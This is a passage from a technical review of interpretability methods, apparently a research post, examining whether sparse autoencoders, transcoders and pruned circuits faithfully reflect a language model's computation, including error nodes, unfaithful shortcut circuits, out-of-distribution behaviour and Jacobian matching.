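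Error nodes can also look more important than they are. Braun and colleagues' plain end-to-end SAE at layer 6 shrinks its output to 31% of the original length. If shrinkage were its only error, an activation $a$ would give an output of $0.31a$ and an error of $0.69a$. Because attribution is linear, the error node would be credited with 69% of the activation's effect on every later feature and on the model's output. Yet the features would have lost no information, and the next normalisation would undo the shrinkage if the SAE's output replaced the activation. A fairer graph would first multiply the SAE's output by the number that brings it closest to the original activation, and count only the remaining difference as error.

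Nobody appears to have measured the influence of error nodes before and after KL fine-tuning. Karvonen suggested that fine-tuning could help circuit analysis but did not test this. His SAEs would suit the experiment because the fine-tuned dictionary starts as a copy of the local one, and the squared error in its loss limits shrinkage. One could draw graphs for the same prompts with each dictionary, then compare the error's net effect on the output and its share of the input to intermediate features. If both fell after fine-tuning, the new features would probably have captured some of the missing computation. If only the effect on the output fell, the computation would still be hidden. If the error vector grew longer but barely affected the output or the intermediate features, that would suggest fine-tuning had discarded something the model doesn't use, at least on those prompts.

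### A missing step in a graph without errors

A graph can be wrong even when the dictionary makes no error at all. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that they knew its true circuit. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is $1$ or $-1$ and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer detects differences:

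$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$r = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4 - 1)$$

If both pairs differ, the four values sum to 2 and $r$ is 1. Otherwise $r$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 features per layer. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. With enough pressure towards sparsity, however, it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final result directly. The other four detected that one of the pairs was equal.

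The graph therefore runs directly from the inputs to the result. It has no errors, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1, but it leaves out the second layer's calculation. An intervention shows the difference. When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, we get $h_1 = h_3 = r = 1$. Setting $h_1$ to 0 after the first layer lowers the original network's result to $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$, but the transcoder's result stays at 1 because the feature that produces it depends only on the original inputs.

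The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature costs

$$\lambda \tanh\big(\kappa\, \|W_i\|\, z_i\big)$$

where $W_i$ joins together everything the feature writes to all layers, and $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are constants. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the next, the length of $W_i$ rises only to $\sqrt2$. For small values, where tanh is almost a straight line, the cost goes up by about 41%. A separate feature for the second layer would raise it by 100%. For large values, tanh levels off, and the extra vector is almost free.

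The replacement score rewards the same shortcut. If each step in a graph is 80% explained, merging two steps into one raises the score from 0.64 to 0.80, even if the original model takes two steps.

Ameisen and colleagues had already seen something similar. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features at layer 1. Much of this simplification is useful, because one feature that several layers amplify doesn't need seven nodes. But the per-layer graph also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph loses this interaction. They write that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful if the original model works that way.

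### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

The researchers who built the Boolean example looked for the same shortcut in language models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10,000 features per layer on GPT-2 small. Its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained with an otherwise matching setup had similar numbers of active features (L0) across layers, so the imbalance does not simply reflect GPT-2's activations.

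For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared graphs from public transcoders. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, the contribution accumulated steadily with depth. This comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders. In both models, merging repeated features, which cross-layer transcoders are designed to do, would be enough to shift features towards early layers. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits.

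They also studied how Gemma recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had abstract features in later layers that were active on varied prompts and could steer the model's output. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, so a person using it would have reached a different conclusion about how the model recalls the text.

One critic thought the licence example might only show a transcoder missing a feature, as every dictionary does. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty makes features in the middle of a computation especially likely to go missing. Their Boolean example supports this, but one licence text can't establish that this effect is common in language models.

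The same critic pointed out that a single layer can compute the Boolean function, so the transcoder's use of a single layer may not matter. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network gets its answer. A second critic cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing values other than $1$ and $-1$. The intervention on $h_1$ already produces one wrong prediction, although it changes the network's internal state rather than its input.

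Changing the penalty alone may not fix the problem. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, separately penalizing what a feature writes to each layer had little effect on the distribution of active features across layers.

These transcoders all used a local loss, summed over the layers, rather than a downstream loss. The local loss measures errors in each layer's output but not in how one output leads to the next, so skipping steps is not unique to downstream losses.

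A downstream loss would still leave more room to hide computation. If the only target in the Boolean example were $r$, a transcoder could drop $h_1$ to $h_4$. It would need four features, one for each input that makes the expression true, and its L0 would be 0.25. The whole intermediate step would then be in the first layer's error node. But no feature would take input from that node, and it would contribute nothing along the direction of $r$. On an input that makes the expression true, its influence would be zero and both scores would still be 1. Including error nodes therefore does not guarantee that a missing step will show up, because the graph measures their influence on the replacement model's features, not on the original model's computation.

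Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching activations at each layer, not just the output, will help keep their transcoders faithful, but they found that the match with the original model is far from complete. When they perturbed an upstream feature in both models, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the agreement got much worse over later layers. The largest dictionaries had better reconstructions than smaller ones but did slightly worse on this test.

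### Circuits pruned to perform a task

Some circuit methods have no error nodes because they do not use a dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. To find the circuit for a narrow task, they trained a mask that sets as many parts as possible to their average values while keeping the task loss low. This is a looser target than the KL divergence because it compares the circuit's answers with the correct ones rather than with the original model's predictions.

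Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments and confirmed that these models yield small circuits that look interpretable. However, he found that the same pruning method could also produce a circuit with a low loss on a nonsensical task. Some pruned circuits spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens, although the original model relied on uneven attention for the same task. In others, a node had a different function than in the original model. He also found circuits that no longer matched the model on slightly different inputs.

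The result on the nonsensical task is the most damaging, because it shows that pruning can assemble a solution that the model was not using. A mask over 1,000 nodes has $2^{1000}$ possible settings, and training searches them for one that gives the right answers. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a well-chosen mask can make a network with random weights classify images well. A low task loss after pruning is therefore weak evidence of how the unpruned model does the task.

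Drori's results do not show that any published circuit is wrong, and a circuit's parts may well play the same role in the full model. Checking this requires the full model, for example to compare each node's activations and attention patterns before and after pruning. Marks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing nodes according to their estimated effect in the intact model, rather than searching for a combination that performs well after the other nodes are removed.

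## Behaviour away from the training data

A downstream loss constrains a dictionary's effect on the output only on average, and only on the training text. Two different computations can agree there and still produce different outputs on other text. For example, the dictionary that replaced "inside a quotation" with a feature for the ends of sentences would often match the original model on news articles, where many quotations are one sentence long. But in a novel where a character talks for a whole paragraph, the model with the dictionary would tend to close the quotation after the first sentence, while the original model would leave it open.

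Text unlike the training data is therefore a better test than more text of the same kind, because training has never pushed the two computations to agree on it. But a dictionary may also fail on such text because it lacks features for things that were rare in its training data, and locally trained dictionaries have that problem too. To attribute a failure to the downstream loss, one has to show that end-to-end dictionaries fail more than local ones.

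### A memorised input in a toy model

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder matches its training data by a method the original network does not use. The network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between $-1$ and $1$. A transcoder trained on this data easily finds the right solution, with one feature for the positive values of each $x_i$ and one for the negative values.

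Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over, in one case as 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ sets the feature's slope and $b$ its threshold. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the input $p$ gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes exactly $p$, the correct answer. One feature now does the work of three. The ordinary features for those three numbers also shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$.

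The original network does not treat $p$ specially. If the third number in the input drops from 1 to 0.9, it outputs $(1, 1, 0.9)$. The memorising feature alone would output $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, because it responds only to the sum of the three numbers.

The feature appears only if the data contain the repeated input and the training rewards sparsity. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty controls how much the transcoder memorises. Real training text often repeats passages such as software licences and website notices. A language model may well memorise some of these, and a feature for a memorised passage would then be faithful. The dictionary is wrong when it memorises something that the model computes.

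Olah trained this transcoder on a local loss. But the toy network has only one layer, so the layer's output is also the network's output, and a downstream loss would allow the same shortcut. In a deeper network, a local loss at least penalizes errors in every layer's output. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat its results as preliminary.

### Matching the response to small changes

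Olah's proposed remedy is to make the transcoder respond to small changes as the original layer does. At $p$, the original layer's Jacobian over the first three numbers is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input. With $\lambda = 1$, the memorising feature's Jacobian has a 1 in all nine places. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\big\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \big\|_F^2$$

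This is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries, which is 6 in the example. Changing the slope can't bring it to zero. The smallest possible value for this feature is 2, at $\lambda = \tfrac13$.

Calculating every entry would be extremely expensive in a real layer, so Olah estimates the penalty from random vectors $v$:

$$\big\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \big\|_F^2 = K\, \mathbb{E}_v \big\| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \big\|_2^2$$

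The constant $K$ depends on the length of $v$, and is 1 if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose each of the three entries is $1$ or $-1$. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries all have the same sign give a squared difference of 12, and the other six give 4. The average is 6, which is the correct value. Training needs only a few such vectors at each step, and using them takes little compute with backpropagation.

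With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared from the toy model, although the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly off.

A transcoder can use barely active features to correct its Jacobian without learning the right computation. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep slope even when its activation is small. If its activation is 0.01 and its slope is 100, it adds almost nothing to an ordinary sparsity penalty but changes the Jacobian a great deal. Olah found that a tanh sparsity penalty helps, because it comes closer to counting active features. He also suggests penalising each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which depends only on the sizes of its input and output weights.

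A perfect match may not be desirable. Under superposition, a feature might be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. An explanation of what the layer is doing on this input should leave out the nine small values.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures this match in real models as the cosine similarity between the replacement's Jacobian and the original MLP's, each flattened into a vector. In Gemma 3 4B, transcoders scored about 0.3. Even with the best rescaling, a Jacobian with that score accounts for only about 9% of the original's squared norm.

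Nearly all the agreement came from "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These features alone scored about as well as the whole transcoder, while all the others together scored about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, without a transcoder, matched or beat the transcoder's score.

The low score is hard to interpret. Some of the missing 91% may be the small singular values that Olah would leave out. The pruned neurons are part of the real computation but don't score much better, so keeping only a few active units may be enough to lower the score. The contrast between neuron features and the rest is more informative, since both belong to the same sparse transcoder. It suggests that most other features do not follow the layer's response to small changes, so they may give wrong outputs on nearby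 inputs outside the training data. The Jacobian covers only very small changes, and the researchers made no larger interventions, so they did not test this directly.

The transcoders in this comparison mainly test local training, but the paper also uses a downstream loss. Pruned neurons alone reproduced the model's predictions badly. Passing their combined output through a linear map, trained on a mix of squared error and KL divergence, brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the squared error stayed much higher than theirs.

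Researchers have concluded that some of what transcoders capture has no bearing on the model's behaviour. Leaving it out would then be discarding computation rather than hiding it, which is plausible because the neurons belong to the original model. But the linear map is not part of the original model, and it could have learned to compensate for the missing neurons in a way that works only on ordinary text. Measuring the Jacobian match and the KL divergence on unfamiliar text, with the map in place, would help show whether it did.

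### Longer passages and reworded sentences

A 2024 test of public SAEs for GPT-2 small provided early evidence that SAEs can work poorly on unfamiliar inputs. The SAEs were trained with a local loss on 128-token passages of web text, then tested on 1,024-token passages of the same kind of text. They behaved normally up to position 128. Beyond it, the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the damage to the model's predictions all rose sharply, most of all in the early layers.

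Inserting an SAE also reduced GPT-2 small's accuracy on a reading test. Each question gave the model 20 sentences from a children's book and asked it to fill in a missing word in the next one. The model got 41.9% right without an SAE and almost none right with one in an early layer. With one in a late layer, it kept about two-thirds of its original accuracy. This may be partly because GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, and the SAEs were not trained on the vectors for later positions. That probably explains the errors at the first layer, but position vectors make up only a small part of the activations in later layers.

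Later SAEs did much better. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained local SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Llama encodes position inside its attention layers instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream, which may have helped. The test measured only reconstruction, so the effect on predictions could have been larger or smaller.

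*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained SAEs on text that the language model itself had generated. These SAEs performed more consistently across several test datasets than SAEs trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Training an end-to-end dictionary on model-generated text would only widen the range of inputs on which its output has to match.

A small change of wording can alter which features are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. The overlap in the table is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists, averaged over layers.

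| Dictionary | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means about 5 did. Someone who used the features to judge what a text is about could reach a different conclusion after a harmless edit.

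A change in features after a synonym replacement is not necessarily a flaw in the dictionary. A synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. If the model's computation changes, a faithful dictionary's features should change too.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how well the dictionaries approximate the model on such inputs. They took a continuous region of activations around those of a sentence and its rewordings, and used formal verification to calculate a guaranteed limit $\delta$ on the error:

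$$\big\| a - \text{SAE}(a) \big\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every activation } a \text{ in the region}$$

The left side is the largest error in any one of the activation's numbers. Retraining a public SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that penalises the whole set of possible errors cut the guaranteed limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. But only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after a rewording. So a dictionary can approximate activations reliably while its explanation of them remains unstable, though the instability may come from the model itself.

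All of this training used local errors. The approach would be attractive for end-to-end dictionaries because it replaces the average error with the worst-case error, which is where computation can hide. It would be much harder to apply, though, because the guarantee would have to cover every layer from the dictionary to the output instead of just one, and current verifiers cannot handle a whole language model.

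### Average KL as a guide to other behaviour

End-to-end training minimises KL divergence on ordinary text, so it matters how well that measure predicts performance on anything else. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its readout-preserving SAEs, which were trained without KL, still had 1 to 3% lower KL divergence on 2,048 passages of web text than matching SAEs trained on squared error alone.

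Yet these SAEs did worse at identifying which of two people receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Over 2,048 such prompts, they were less accurate in all three pairs of SAEs, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

The differences are small, and these are not end-to-end SAEs. But in end-to-end SAEs too, average KL and performance on a particular task can move in opposite directions. End-to-end training optimizes the average much more strongly, so it has more opportunity to weaken a narrow skill for a small gain on common text. It could also improve performance on prompts that need that skill, if they depend on features that also help with ordinary text.

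A more formal approach also relies on averages. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use SAEs to calculate an upper limit on a language model's expected loss. Apart from margins for sampling error, the limit is

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\, \eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss. $R(h)$ is the loss after inserting an SAE restricted to features seen in a calibration text, and $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss from inserting the unrestricted SAE. The last term, $\eta\Delta$, covers new text that needs other features, where $\eta$ is the frequency of such text and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal consider a limit informative if it is below the loss of a uniform random guess.

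They applied this to public, locally trained SAEs. For Llama 3 8B, a random guess has a loss of 16.97 bits. With the SAE at layer 30, the three terms add up to 7.17 bits, but at layer 4 they add up to 26.29. Other measures show the same pattern:

| SAE at layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top prediction | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 0 | 100% | 63% |
| 4 | 12.1 | 1% | 27% |
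| 16 | 5.9 | 18% | 40% |
| 24 | 3.0 | 47% | 54% |
| 30 | 1.1 | 67% | 58% |

The researchers traced the error through the network to find out why early layers do worse. The SAEs at layers 4 and 8 distorted the activations noticeably from the start, and the next one or two layers amplified the error severely. With SAEs at layers 24 to 30, the error started small and hardly grew. In GPT-2 small, the limit barely depended on the layer, so this pattern does not hold in every model.

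The Llama figures probably exaggerate the problem, because those SAEs were trained with 192 active features but tested with only 64. They were therefore operating outside their training conditions even on ordinary text.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept the calibration features fixed and changed the text. The limits remained informative when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when every token was random. The second result is weak evidence about SAEs, because no model can have an expected loss below that of a random guess when every token is equally likely, so even a perfect SAE would fail this test. The change in $\epsilon$ is a better guide to the SAE's own failure.

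This kind of certificate would be of little use for end-to-end dictionaries. They are trained to keep the output close to the original, so they should get a good limit almost automatically on text like their training data. A dictionary that computed the output differently from the original model would get the same limit. The layer-by-layer measurement would be more useful, especially on new text, because end-to-end training discourages errors that later layers amplify, but only on the training inputs.

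### The missing comparison of local and end-to-end dictionaries

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of local and end-to-end dictionaries on unfamiliar text. For SAEs, the closest evidence is Karvonen's mixed benchmark results after KL fine-tuning, but those benchmarks mostly test how well features match human concepts. Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders failed when the researchers changed each transcoder's inputs, but the kind of text stayed the same.

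Either local or end-to-end dictionaries could do better on text unlike the training data. A local loss makes a dictionary keep directions that the model rarely uses, and some of these may matter on new text. But Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end training partly because local SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network. If they are right, local features would fit the training text too closely. Their broad end-to-end feature for "by" and "from" might work better on an unusual sentence than a cluster of features for particular phrases.

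Their public SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small would suit the experiment. The local SAE and the two end-to-end versions raise CE loss by similar amounts on web text. One could insert each SAE into the model, run the model on source code, poetry, other languages and artificial prompts, and measure how far its predictions move from the original model's. KL divergence is a better measure here than CE loss, because GPT-2 small predicts some of this text badly.

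How much the KL grows from web text to new text matters most. Suppose it is 0.15 on web text for both the local and the plain end-to-end SAE, but on source code it rises to 0.4 for the local SAE and 1.2 for the end-to-end SAE. The end-to-end SAE would have lost something that the model needs for code. One could test this by scrambling the omitted material in the original model, as Braun and colleagues did for one direction. If that changed the output only on code, the SAE had discarded something the model didn't use on web text, but if it changed the output on web text too, the SAE had been hiding a computation.

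The local SAE has far more active features per token (a higher L0) than the plain end-to-end one, so sparsity alone might explain a difference between them. Comparing pairs with similar L0 would help, as would using Karvonen's fine-tuned TopK SAEs, which keep the L0 of the local ones they start from. An average could also hide a serious failure on a few tokens, as in the example of the rare bracket-tracking direction, so the worst-affected tokens need a separate score.

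Unfamiliar text may not produce unfamiliar activations. A model can process a new topic with ordinary features, so a dictionary's good performance on that topic is only weak evidence that it can handle unusual activations. Sorting tokens by how unusual their activations are would help test this more directly.

Counting how often features are active on new text would not be enough to show how well they detect their concepts. In experiments on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that features can correctly stay off for unfamiliar inputs and still detect their concept poorly on familiar ones. The paper also notes that a reconstruction loss does not explicitly guarantee how features behave outside the training data. Local training is therefore a baseline for this experiment, and may be a weak one.

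### Whether faithfulness is more than correct prediction

Researchers disagree about what such an experiment could prove because they define faithfulness differently. The critic who asked for new inputs in the Boolean example counts only wrong predictions as failures, so by that standard a dictionary that gives the right output on every input is faithful.

Georg Lange, who co-wrote *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school. Their outputs would match on every new pair, but their internal circuits would be different.

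The difference has consequences inside the model. To work out 47 × 23, repeated addition starts with 47, while the school method starts with 3 × 47 = 141. Damage to the stored multiplication tables would break the school method but not repeated addition. Anyone editing the model, or predicting how further training would change it, would need to know which method it used.

A defender of the critic's view could accept all this and count such interventions as new inputs to the later part of the model. The two sides would then disagree only about methods that match under every possible intervention, which seems to have no practical consequences. The disagreement matters more for the tests people actually run. Correct output on new text is weaker evidence than correct output after internal changes, and an end-to-end dictionary could handle new text correctly but still fail when the model's internals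 are changed.

Olah considers faithfulness more important than simplicity in an explanation. If a dictionary splits one mechanism into too many features, the explanation is harder to understand, but people can still learn true things from it. If it describes the wrong mechanism, they may trust an explanation that fails in the cases they most wanted to predict. He also expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree. A dictionary might follow the model closely on rewritten sentences, less closely on source code, and hardly at all after someone deletes a feature, so a single faithfulness score would mean little without the range of changes it covers.
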